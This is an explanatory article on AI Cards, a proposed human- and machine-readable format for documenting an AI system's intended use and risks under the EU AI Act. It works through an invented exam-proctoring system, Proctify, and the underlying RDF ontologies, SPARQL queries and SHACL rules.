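# AI Cards: summarising AI systems and their risks for the EU AI Act

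## What the EU AI Act requires providers to document

An AI Card summarises one intended use of an AI system and the risks of that use. It has two linked parts, a one-page visual summary for people and a data file for software. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues proposed the format in *AI Cards*, a June 2024 preprint that was presented at the Annual Privacy Forum in Karlstad, Sweden, that September. The lead author, Delaram Golpayegani of Trinity College Dublin, revised the format in her 2025 doctoral thesis.

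Three of the paper's seven authors (Isabelle Hupont, Cecilia Panigutti and Sven Schade) worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The team also consulted Commission researchers who work on digital policy. "AI Cards" states that the views are its authors' own and do not represent an official Commission position.

AI Cards are designed around the documentation duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

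### Systems and people under the Act

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. For some other systems, it requires only transparency. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on the remaining systems.

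The Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product laws listed in Annex I require a third-party check. In the second, the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Software that watches students for signs of cheating during exams falls under education.

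Suppose a company develops such software and sells it to a public university. The company is the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider has to do most of the paperwork. The university is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. Golpayegani and colleagues call the students AI subjects, meaning people the system's output affects.

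Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. Under Article 3, the provider defines this purpose in its instructions, sales and promotional statements, and technical documentation. A video analysis system marketed for supervising exams is high-risk, but the same system sold for another use might not be.

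### How the documents feed one another

Article 9 requires the provider to run and document a risk management system, a process that continues throughout the AI system's life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It adopts measures against those risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It updates the results as new information comes in.

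Article 11 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation before a system reaches the market and to keep the documentation up to date. It must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, from the system's design and data to its testing and risk management. Providers must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years.

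The provider must also give deployers instructions for use, which form part of the technical documentation. Article 13 requires them to set out the intended purpose, the system's accuracy and limits, the circumstances that may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The university needs these instructions because, under Article 27, a public body must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and must take the provider's information into account.

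Before the system is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Golpayegani and colleagues identify two key inputs to this assessment, the technical documentation and the documentation of the provider's quality management system, which consists of the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, while AI in regulated products follows the procedure set by the relevant product law.

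The provider of an Annex III system must register it under Article 49 in the EU database, which the Commission runs under Article 71. The entry includes the intended purpose and, for most systems, the instructions for use. Most of the database is public, but entries on law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section. Providers of critical infrastructure systems use national registers instead. A public university that uses an Annex III system also registers its use and adds a summary of its fundamental rights assessment.

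Once the system is in use, the provider gathers data on how it performs, under a monitoring plan that is itself part of the technical documentation, and reports serious incidents under Article 73. What it learns goes back into the Article 9 process, and from there into the file. (Readers who consult the 2024 paper will find the articles on the database and on incidents under the numbers 60 and 62, which they had in the Commission's 2021 proposal.)

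An error in one document can therefore spread to several others. If the company describes the intended purpose too loosely, its risk assessment may miss some of the people affected, and the university will start its own assessment from the same incomplete account. Access to this information is also unequal. The technical documentation is long and partly confidential, and Golpayegani and colleagues observe that many people with a stake in a system are not technical experts. The paper therefore proposes a summary that conveys the main points without disclosing sensitive detail.

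### When the duties apply, and what changed in 2026

Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to meet these requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Lawmakers did not postpone the registration duty in Article 49 itself, but it is in effect delayed too, because it applies to systems classified under Article 6, which they did postpone.

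The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. This exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Exam software that a public university buys in 2027 could therefore run for more than two years without documentation that meets Article 11.

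The Omnibus did not change the core of Article 11, and Annex IV still sets the minimum for every provider. The 2024 text already let small and medium-sized firms supply the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extends this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized class.

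Registration became lighter only for systems that fall within an Annex III area but that their providers judge to pose no significant risk. Providers must still register these systems and state which of the Act's exemptions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the member states where they sell the system. Providers keep the full assessment on file and national authorities can ask for it, so the change mainly affects members of the public who want to know why a provider considers its system harmless.

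Another amendment, to Article 77, is more directly relevant to AI Cards. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, may obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, and are now entitled to receive it in a machine-readable format. This creates a use for structured files like those Golpayegani and colleagues propose, but the article does not specify a format or oblige providers to adopt AI Cards.

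### Three difficulties with Article 11

Golpayegani and colleagues find three practical problems in the duty to write the technical documentation in advance and keep it current.

One difficulty is that providers often lack the information they must document. Annex IV requires details such as how the training data was labelled, but developers commonly build on data and pre-trained models from other firms. Companies therefore have to prepare the documentation together and exchange sensitive, sometimes confidential material. *AI Cards* leaves aside the questions of trust and liability that this raises.

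Article 25 of the Act addresses part of this by requiring the provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider will get. The Omnibus expressly included AI models among the things supplied and made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. It also specified what a company must provide when another firm turns its product into a high-risk system: sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A company can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from the written agreement, so a provider that uses those components has to rely on what their makers have published. The Act does not prescribe a common format for exchanging this information,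 and a shared data file could help with that.

Another difficulty is that the provider must write the file before the system is in use, but some risks depend on a setting the provider has not seen. For example, a university may run the exam software in crowded student housing, where other people walk past the camera. Trials in real conditions help, as do regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises testing before release. Golpayegani and colleagues doubt that such trials will reveal everything, and suggest involving prospective users early and collecting feedback after release. The Act's monitoring plan helps with collecting feedback. The Commission had been due to impose a binding template for the plan, but under the Omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

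Lastly, "AI Cards" considers which changes oblige a provider to revise the file to keep it "up to date". According to the paper, the Act's concept of a substantial modification answers this only in part. The Act's final text defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count, so providers of systems that keep learning have a reason to describe the expected changes at the outset.

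Many ordinary changes remain hard to classify. A supplier may release a new version of its model, or the provider may adjust the threshold at which the exam software raises an alarm. Either change could alter the rate of false accusations without changing the intended purpose, and the provider has to judge whether it affects compliance. Even a change that falls short of the legal threshold may make a statement in the file out of date.

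### Why providers depend on standards

The Act sets out what a provider must achieve but gives little detail on how. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, Annex IV describes most of its items only at a high level. For example, it requires a provider to describe its risk management system, but doesn't specify how finely to break down the risks or what evidence will satisfy an assessor.

European standards are supposed to supply this detail. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. It then reviews each finished standard against the Act, as its *General FAQ* explains, and cites those that pass in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Providers may choose not to follow these standards, but they must then demonstrate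 compliance themselves.

The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both. In response, the two organisations adopted a faster procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A draft approved at the public enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are held over for the next version. Providers get a text sooner, but its drafters already expect to revise it. The process has also been criticised for its secrecy. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked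 the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

So far only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, is complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first to support the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), was a draft at the enquiry stage in May 2026. On 21 October, European Parliament Research still listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

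In 2024, Golpayegani and colleagues noted that the Commission's draft request for standards did not include any on documenting data, models or AI systems, and they knew of no other project to write one. They offered their analysis of Annex IV, which sets out what technical documentation must contain, as a possible starting point for future standards and templates.

For risk management, *AI Cards* draws on two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. Both were already known to be inadequate for Article 9. Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre had reached that conclusion in 2023, in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, and Panigutti was an author of both works. A central reason is that the definitions of risk differ. ISO/IEC 23894 treats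 risk as the effect of uncertainty, with no necessary link to people, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company could therefore manage uncertainty about its own sales or reputation well under the ISO definition and still neglect a student whom its software wrongly accuses.

The standards were nonetheless useful for a more limited task, which was to find out what records a risk management process produces. The authors took the list of organisational activities from the common structure of ISO management standards and, for each activity, noted the information that the two documents call for. They sorted the results into four groups:

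- the context of the system and the organisation, including the intended purpose
- the risk management system itself, with its policies, responsibilities and resources
- the processes followed in planning, during operation and afterwards
- the results, such as each risk's likelihood, severity, sources and consequences

Recording all of this does not by itself show that a provider meets Article 9. Golpayegani and colleagues say the list will need updating once the Act's harmonised standards are available.

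## What an AI Card shows and which legal duties it covers

An AI Card covers a single intended use. A company that sells the same video software to universities for exams and to employers for job tests therefore needs two cards, since the risks and the people affected may differ. Each card describes the system as a whole and links to the makers' own documents for details of the models and datasets inside it. It omits the company's internal processes and the details of its management systems. The format is the same for every sector, so a card for exam software has no fields specific to education.

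Golpayegani and colleagues designed the card as a summary for a wide readership, from auditors and policymakers to deployers and AI subjects, with confidentiality and non-technical readers in mind. They broke Annex IV down into items and kept those within the card's scope. Many of these were still too detailed for one page, and some were also too sensitive, according to Golpayegani's doctoral thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act’s Risk Management and Documentation* (2025). The team condensed these items into visual aids, such as a chart of the system's qualities.

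Each card has nine sections and also lists its own version number, issue date, language, publisher and contact details, with a link to the data file. The 2025 revision adds a link to the system's entry in the EU database.

### The intended use of Proctify

The example AI Card describes Proctify, an invented system that supervises online exams. A webcam films the student throughout the exam. Software extracts head position, gaze direction and the location of facial landmarks, then passes these to a model that the provider trained in-house. If the model classifies the student's behaviour as suspicious, for example because the student looks away from the screen or leaves the room, the interface raises an alarm and a human instructor decides what to do.

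The card's general information section identifies the system and the companies responsible for it. Proctify, version 1.0.2, is software that uses deep learning, and an invented company called AIEduX is both its provider and its developer.

The intended use section originally had five concepts:

- **Domain**, the sector in which the deployer uses the system. For Proctify this is education.
- **Purpose**, the end goal. Proctify's main purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during tests.
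- **Capability**, the technology that makes the purpose achievable. Proctify's entry is facial recognition.
- **Deployer**, in this case a university.
- **AI subject**, in this case the student and any other occupant of the room.

"Purpose" is narrower here than the Act's "intended purpose", which also includes the context and conditions of use. The five concepts together come closer to the legal term.

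Golpayegani derived the five concepts by annotating the 25 categories of high-risk use in Annex III and looking for the smallest set that would distinguish them. In her analysis, the category for exam monitoring combines the education domain, the purpose of monitoring or detecting prohibited behaviour in tests, an educational or training institution as deployer, and a student as subject. The system can have any capability. Proctify fits this category, so it is probably high-risk. She repeated the exercise on five versions of the Act, from the 2021 proposal to the final text, and the same concepts were enough each time. For the two Annex I product laws she examined, on toys and medical devices, she also needed modality, the form in which the system reaches the market.

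The thesis adds a sixth concept, locality, which is the kind of place where the deployer uses the system. It does so because its analysis of the practices that Article 5 bans showed that some of the bans depend on place. For example, police use of real-time remote biometric identification falls under Article 5 when it happens in publicly accessible spaces.

These fields are only as informative as the words the provider puts in them, and even the worked example, Proctify, uses some terms imprecisely. Its capability field lists "facial recognition", which usually means identifying someone, but the system's description is about how a face moves. A reader who relied on that field alone could misunderstand what the software does to students. The specification also lists "video analysis" as a purpose, although it is a means of catching cheats.

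### Components, data and the people involved

The card's key components section lists the name and version of each part of the system, with a link to its documentation or an identifier. Proctify's parts include a facial analysis toolkit, the in-house model and the dataset used to train it. The 2025 version also lists the hardware the system runs on.

The links help only if the makers of the components have published something useful. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical recruitment system built around another company's general-purpose model. They conclude that the provider of such a system may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, which would make it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. A card for that system could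 list every component and still link to very little useful information.

The data processing section changed most between the two versions. In 2024 it showed whether the system processed personal data, the category of that data (such as biometric), and whether anyone had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the risk study that EU data protection law requires for some processing. It also marked non-personal, anonymised and licensed data. After survey participants commented on the section, Golpayegani rebuilt it around the processing, its legal basis and the source of the data. For Proctify, the legal basis would presumably be consent, since students explicitly agree to the recording. The new fields give more detail about why the provider may use the data. However, the thesis's description of the section no longer mentions the impact assessment or a separate category for sensitive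 data, both of which would alert a reader to privacy risks.

The human involvement section covers two groups, the AI subjects and the end-users who work with the system's output. Proctify's end-users are the instructors, while the university as a whole is the deployer. The section also gives the system's level of automation, which is partial for Proctify, and describes each group's involvement in four respects.

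One distinction is whether a person's involvement is intended. The student taking the exam is an intended subject, while a flatmate who walks behind the chair is an unintended one, even though the camera films both and the flatmate's presence can set off an alarm. This is useful because an assessment of only the student would leave out someone who never agreed to the recording.

The section also shows whether people interact actively with the system and whether anyone has informed them of it. Students actively interact with Proctify, but students at a paper exam under AI-equipped security cameras would not. Finally, it shows how much control people have over the output, using six levels adapted from a framework by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation:

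- They can opt in to the output.
- They can opt out of it.
- They can challenge it.
- They can correct it.
- They can reverse it afterwards.
- They cannot opt out of it.

These levels do not form a single scale. A student might be unable to opt out of an alarm but still able to challenge it, so a card that showed only one level could make the student's position look better or worse than it is.

### From a risk to its control

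*AI Cards* describes four risks that the provider found in Proctify. The system may be less accurate for students with darker skin, and it may raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It raises more false alarms and misses more cheating for students with health conditions or disabilities that affect their facial behaviour. Instructors may also trust its alarms too much.

The thesis defines terms for tracing such risks. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and an impact is the effect of that outcome on individuals, groups, society or the environment. A control is a measure to detect, reduce or eliminate the risk, its source or anything that follows from it.

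The description of Proctify lists risks and their impacts but omits the consequences that connect them. The most likely consequence of the software's lower accuracy on darker skin is that it misreads a student's gaze and flags someone who has done nothing wrong. The listed impacts are harm to students' mental health, future careers, and rights to dignity and non-discrimination.

The controls could then work at different points. A demographically diverse dataset addresses the probable source of the error, and frequent accuracy tests can detect it. Expert proctors and a clear protocol for alarms can keep a false alarm from turning into an accusation. The last two depend on human judgement, so they are weakened by the risk that instructors trust the alarms too much. Matching the measures to these points is an interpretation, because the paper lists them for the system as a whole.

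The visual page leaves most of this out. Its risk profile summarises the likelihood, severity and residual risk (the risk that remains after the controls) for health and safety, fundamental rights, society, and the environment. The 2024 version listed "rights", which Golpayegani changed to "fundamental rights" after a participant asked which rights it meant. The profile also shows whether the provider has applied technical, human oversight, cybersecurity, transparency or logging measures.

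A student with darker skin could therefore learn that Proctify poses some risk to fundamental rights, but not that the risk concerns skin colour or how much worse the error rate is. Golpayegani and colleagues accept this limit on the visual page and note that the data file can hold the details, though that helps an auditor more than the student.

### Quality, planned changes and compliance

The quality section is a radar chart with one spoke for each quality of the system. The authors recommend including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the three that Article 15 of the Act names. Proctify's specification measures its alarms by precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of suspicious behaviour that triggers an alarm) and the F-score, which combines the two. Providers that choose different measures could produce similar charts for systems of very different quality.

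Proctify's specification lists a change of model under pre-determined changes. The 2024 card gave the subject and frequency of each change and its possible effects on performance and risk. The thesis instead lists the entity that changes, the frequency and the purpose. A university could learn from the new fields why AIEduX intends to replace the model, but not whether the replacement might produce more false alarms.

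The last section, compliance and certification, lists the main digital laws the system complies with, the standards it or its provider meets, and any codes of conduct. Proctify's specification names the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Ireland's data protection law, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. The provider supplies this list, and an entry does not mean that an outside body has checked the claim.

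### How much of Annex IV the card covers

The table compares the revised card with the nine points of Annex IV in the final Act. "Covered" would mean the card contains everything a point requires, and "summarised" would mean it contains part of that information or a condensed version.

| Annex IV point | Related card sections | Result | What the card leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General description of the system | General information, intended use, key components | Summarised | Interaction with other hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use |
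| 2. Elements of the system and their development | Key components, data processing, quality, pre-determined changes | Summarised | Design choices, data labelling, test logs and signed reports |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Human involvement, risk profile, quality | Summarised | Accuracy for specific groups, unintended outcomes, input specifications |
| 4. Appropriateness of the performance metrics | None | Absent | Why the metrics suit this system |
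| 5. Risk management system | Risk profile | Summarised | Individual risks, methods, responsibilities |
| 6. Changes made during the system's life | None | Absent | What the provider changed |
| 7. Standards applied | Compliance and certification | Summarised | Whether the provider applied each standard in full, and any alternative solutions |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | None | Absent | A copy of the provider's formal declaration |
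| 9. Monitoring after release | None | Absent | The evaluation system and the monitoring plan |

The results for points 5 and 9 follow from Golpayegani's analysis. She excludes organisational processes and the details of management systems from the card, which rules out full coverage of point 5, and she treats the evaluation plan in point 9 as part of the management system. Her Appendix D breaks Annex IV into items of information but does not assign them to sections of the card, so the other pairings and results are interpretation. The result for point 6 is the most debatable. A reader could notice some changes by comparing successive cards, but the card has no field for describing past changes, since its section on changes covers only future ones.

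The card does not fully cover any of the nine points. It comes closest on point 1, because it gives the purpose, provider, version, form and hardware. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the documentation to give authorities and notified bodies, clearly and comprehensively, the information they need to assess compliance. An assessor with only Proctify's card could not check how the provider labelled its data or read any test reports. A small firm also cannot submit a card as its simplified documentation, because the Act requires it to use the Commission's form.

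"AI Cards" bases its analysis of Annex IV on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had eight points. Golpayegani kept that version because researchers at the Joint Research Centre had validated it, and she judged that the final text required only minimal changes. Her judgement is fair for most of the list, but point 4, which requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate, is new and matters for a system like Proctify. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam, and 100 of them have darker skin. The software flags 100 students, 90 of them correctly, so its precision is 90 per cent, which looks good on a chart. If eight of the ten false alarms fall on students with darker skin, however, the software has wrongly flagged 8 per cent of that group and about 0.2 per cent of everyone else. The provider would then find it hard to defend overall precision as an appropriate metric.

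### If Proctify also inferred emotions

Suppose AIEduX adds a function that infers anxiety from students' faces and treats it as a sign of cheating. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the imbalance of power in these settings, and notes that emotion recognition outside the ban is high-risk. A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

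The Commission's guidelines distinguish between observing an expression and inferring a feeling from it. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software may identify a smile, but concluding that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that the guidelines' examples of banned uses include emotion recognition by an educational institution during admission tests. According to EPALE, an online platform for adult learning, eye-tracking that looks for unauthorised material in online exams is allowed as long as it does not infer emotions. The original Proctify appears to be permitted, but the new function would very probably make it a banned use.

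Even the original might fall under the ban in Article 5(1)(f). *Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the ban, points out that it also covers intentions, a term the Act does not clarify. On a protective reading, the ban would extend to exam software that uses biometric cues to attribute an intention to a student, such as a likely intent to glance off-screen. An alarm that reports "looked away for six seconds" is easier to defend than one that reports "probably cheating". Proctify's specification calls its output a "suspicious behaviour alarm", which could describe either.

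If AIEduX declared the new function, an informed reader could spot the problem on the card. Golpayegani describes this ban as applying when the domain is education or employment, the capability is emotion recognition, and the locality is an educational institution or workplace. The domain and capability would appear side by side in the intended use section. The locality could be misleading, though, because a student who takes an online exam at home is not physically in an educational institution. The university has the same power over the student at home, so the reason for the ban still applies.

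If AIEduX did not declare the anxiety detection function, the card would probably not reveal it. The camera records the same video whether or not the software is used to detect anxiety, so the data processing section need not change. "Informed involvement" shows that students know about the AI system, not what it infers about them. The risk profile might show a serious risk to fundamental rights even without anxiety detection, because of the false alarms. The best clue would be the link to the facial analysis toolkit, whose documentation might mention emotion detection, but that would not prove that Proctify uses that feature.

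Golpayegani saw a similar problem with another ban. She thought a provider was highly unlikely to declare that its system's purpose was to distort people's behaviour, so she classed such distortion as a consequence instead. She classes emotion recognition as a capability, so the card depends on the provider to declare it. The provider also supplies the technical documentation, but Annex IV requires this documentation to explain the system's general logic, architecture and expected output. To hide emotion recognition there, AIEduX would have to falsify or omit required information in several places, whereas on the card it would only have to leave one entry out of the capability field.

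## How the machine-readable part works

In 2024, Golpayegani and colleagues judged that a visual page alone would not let people search AI Cards, compare systems or automate updates. So they gave each card a data file that stores the card's information as short, structured statements.

### How a statement becomes part of a graph

The data file stores the statement that Proctify's domain is education as a triple of subject (Proctify), relation (has the domain) and object (education). Each part has an identifier, usually a web address. Two providers that use the same identifier for education therefore refer to the same concept, even if one writes its documents in Polish and the other in English.

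The object of one triple can be the subject of another. For instance, one triple can link Proctify to a risk, and another can link that risk to its consequence. A set of triples forms an RDF graph, named after the Resource Description Framework, the web's standard data model. The graph can be drawn as points joined by labelled arrows.

Proctify's file uses Turtle, a text notation for RDF. These lines come from the extract that Golpayegani prints in her thesis, with others left out:

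```
ex:proctify a airo:AISystem ;
    airo:isAppliedWithinDomain vair:Education ;
    airo:isDeployedBy ex:university ;
    airo:hasAISubject vair:Student, ex:other_occupant ;
    airo:hasRisk ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin ;
    airo:hasRiskControl ex:bias_testing .
```

In words, Proctify is an AI system, its domain is education, and a university deploys it. Its AI subjects are students and anyone else in the room. The system has a risk of inaccuracy for people with darker skin, and the provider applies bias testing as a control. A semicolon means the next line has the same subject, and a comma separates two objects.

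Each term's prefix shows where it comes from. Terms that begin with "airo" or "vair" belong to shared vocabularies, while Golpayegani made up those that begin with "ex" for this example. Software could match Proctify's domain with that of any other system whose file uses "vair:Education", but it could match the skin colour risk with a rival product's similar risk only if both providers also placed the risk in a shared category. Another weakness is that the last line links bias testing to Proctify as a whole rather than to the risk the testing addresses.

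### The division of labour between AIRO and VAIR

The shared terms come from two ontologies, formal vocabularies that define kinds of things and the relations between them. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) supplies general concepts and relations, such as "domain" and "has risk". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies specific values for those concepts, such as "Education".

Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that AIRO has 56 classes (kinds of things), 61 object properties (relations between things) and three properties that attach plain values such as dates. VAIR has 402 classes. The two began as a single ontology, which became hard to manage as it grew. The main concepts barely changed while the Act went through seven versions, but new specific terms kept appearing, so the authors moved those terms into VAIR.

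VAIR has 118 terms for purposes and 44 for risk sources, but only four for consequences and five for impacts. Golpayegani explains that her sources contained little about risks, and that risks depend on context. Providers can add their own terms, but the more they add, the harder it is for software to compare their files. Golpayegani confirmed that VAIR contains every term needed to describe the high-risk uses in Annex III, but did not assess whether it is complete for other purposes.

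AIRO links a risk source to a risk, the risk to its consequence, and the consequence to its impact on people. A control can act on any of these, so the file can record which one each of Proctify's controls addresses.

Golpayegani and colleagues added the separate step for impact to address the mismatch between the ISO and AI Act views of risk. In ISO's vocabulary, a consequence is an outcome that affects objectives, and it need not involve people outside the organisation.

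### Integration into the Data Privacy Vocabulary

Both ontologies are now also part of a larger one, the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which describes how organisations handle personal data, mainly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that develops web standards, produces DPV. AIRO's developers noticed that AIRO and DPV overlapped and asked the group to extend DPV to cover AI. The group reorganised DPV into modules and accepted concepts from AIRO and VAIR. It added modules for AI and the AI Act, and expanded those on technology and risk.

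A provider can now use one vocabulary to describe both its legal basis for filming students and the risks of its exam software. The group also has a process for maintaining the terms, which a doctoral project alone could not guarantee. Golpayegani and colleagues count the group's acceptance of their work as a further expert assessment, but it was not fully independent because Golpayegani and Pandit are also authors of DPV. A community group's output is also not a formal W3C standard. AIRO and VAIR remain available separately, and the 2026 paper found only two studies that reuse AIRO through DPV.

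### Retrieving the fields of a card

SPARQL is the standard language for querying RDF graphs. A query is a pattern of triples with blanks, marked by question marks, and the software finds every way to fill them from the graph. This simplified query retrieves two of Proctify's fields:

```
SELECT ?domain ?deployer
WHERE { ex:proctify airo:isAppliedWithinDomain ?domain ;
                    airo:isDeployedBy ?deployer . }
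```

The result is a one-row table containing "Education" and "university". Golpayegani gives a fuller version that retrieves the domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject of every system in a graph. Software can place query results in the visual card, so a provider that changes the data file can generate a new page without editing it by hand. SPARQL can also change the data, for example to replace a measure that no longer works.

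The fuller query returns six rows for Proctify, one for each combination of the three purposes and two AI subjects in its file, and the software must merge them into a single card. If a file names no deployer, the query returns no row for that system. Anyone using the query to list all the systems in a registry would therefore miss those with incomplete files, which are probably the ones that most need attention.

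Queries can also link a card to documents elsewhere. Golpayegani wrote a short Python script that finds a model's identifier in a system's data file, loads the model card from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and prints the model's licence. This works because Hugging Face stores the licence in a structured field, and the script retrieves only what the model's publisher has declared in such a field.

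### A yes-or-no query about discrimination

A SPARQL query can also return a yes or no. Golpayegani's example tests whether a file records a logging measure against harm to the right to non-discrimination. The query looks for a chain that links the system to a risk, the risk to a consequence, the consequence to an impact, and the impact to that right. It then looks for a logging measure that acts on the risk, the consequence or the impact. The answer is yes if it finds both.

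An equality body that held the files of 500 recruitment systems could use this to quickly see which providers had recorded no such measure.

A yes shows only that the provider has declared a measure, not that the measure works. The answer would still be yes if AIEduX logged every alarm that Proctify raises but nobody checked the logs for a pattern by skin colour. A no can mean that the provider has no logging measure, that it has one but did not record it, or that it linked the measure to the risk source, which AIRO allows but the printed query does not cover.

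### The rule for profiling by law enforcement

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is the standard language for checking an RDF graph against rules. W3C published it in 2017, and that version is still the latest approved standard, though a successor, *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), is in working draft. Golpayegani used SHACL to turn the categories of high-risk use in Annex III into rules that software can apply to a data file.

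Point 6(e) of Annex III covers systems that law enforcement authorities, or EU bodies supporting them, use to profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. Golpayegani's rule translates this into five conditions:

- The domain is law enforcement.
- The purpose is to detect, investigate or prosecute criminal offences.
- The capability is profiling.
- The deployer is a law enforcement authority, someone acting for one, or an EU body.
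- The AI subject is a natural person.

A system that meets all five conditions is likely to be high-risk. A SHACL checker gives details only when a system fails a rule, so a rule requiring all five conditions would produce a failure report for every spelling checker but no details about police profiling software.

Golpayegani therefore wrote the rule as a negation, so that a system passes only if it does *not* meet all five conditions together. Police profiling software meets all five, so it fails, and the checker issues a report with the message she attached to the rule, which cites Annex III, point 6(e), and summarises the clause. A result of "conforms" could confuse a newcomer, because it means that the system matched none of the high-risk categories, not that it complies with the Act.

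She wrote one set of rules for the final Act and another for the version the Council of the EU proposed during the negotiations, so a user can test the same data file against both. If the Commission considered adding a category to Annex III, it could use the same method to find which existing systems the change would affect.

Golpayegani also built a free web tool for people who do not write RDF. The user chooses a value for each of the five concepts from lists taken from VAIR, and the tool creates the graph, runs the rules and shows the result with its legal source.

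### What the rule does with missing and mixed information

A comparison with the specification suggests that the printed 6(e) rule can give wrong results in two situations. This is an interpretation of the published text, and Golpayegani does not report it.

The problem is the test that the rule applies to each field. W3C defines it as a condition that every value in the field must satisfy, so an empty field passes because it has no value that could fail. For example, if the police use a system to detect crimes and its provider leaves the capability field empty, the rule flags the system as high-risk even though the file does not mention profiling.

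The opposite happens when a field contains several values. Suppose the police profile people both to investigate crimes and to plan patrols, and the rule lists only the first purpose. Because patrol planning isn't listed, the whole purpose condition fails, and the rule does not flag a system that point 6(e) covers.

| Contents of the data file | Correct result | Result of the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
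| All five fields match | High-risk | High-risk |
| Capability missing, other fields match | Cannot tell | High-risk |
| All five fields missing | Cannot tell | High-risk |
| Two purposes, only one of them listed, other fields match | High-risk | Not flagged |

A false flag takes up some of the provider's time, but a missed system could reach the market without the documentation that the Act requires. Proctify itself might be missed, because its file lists "facial behaviour analysis" and "video analysis" as purposes alongside the detection of prohibited behaviour. If the rule for exam monitoring has the same structure, those two extra entries would prevent it from flagging Proctify, unless the full file places them under a purpose that the rule lists.

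Golpayegani tested each rule on two invented systems, one that should trigger it and one that should not. These tests might not reveal either problem. The web tool should prevent empty fields because users have to supply all five values, but a provider that checks its own data file doesn't have this protection.

Both problems are easy to fix. SHACL can require at least one value to match instead of every value, which would catch the system with two purposes. An incomplete file would then pass unflagged, so the provider would first need to run a separate rule requiring a value in each field. Golpayegani wrote a rule of this kind for a related catalogue of AI systems, requiring each system to have at least one provider.

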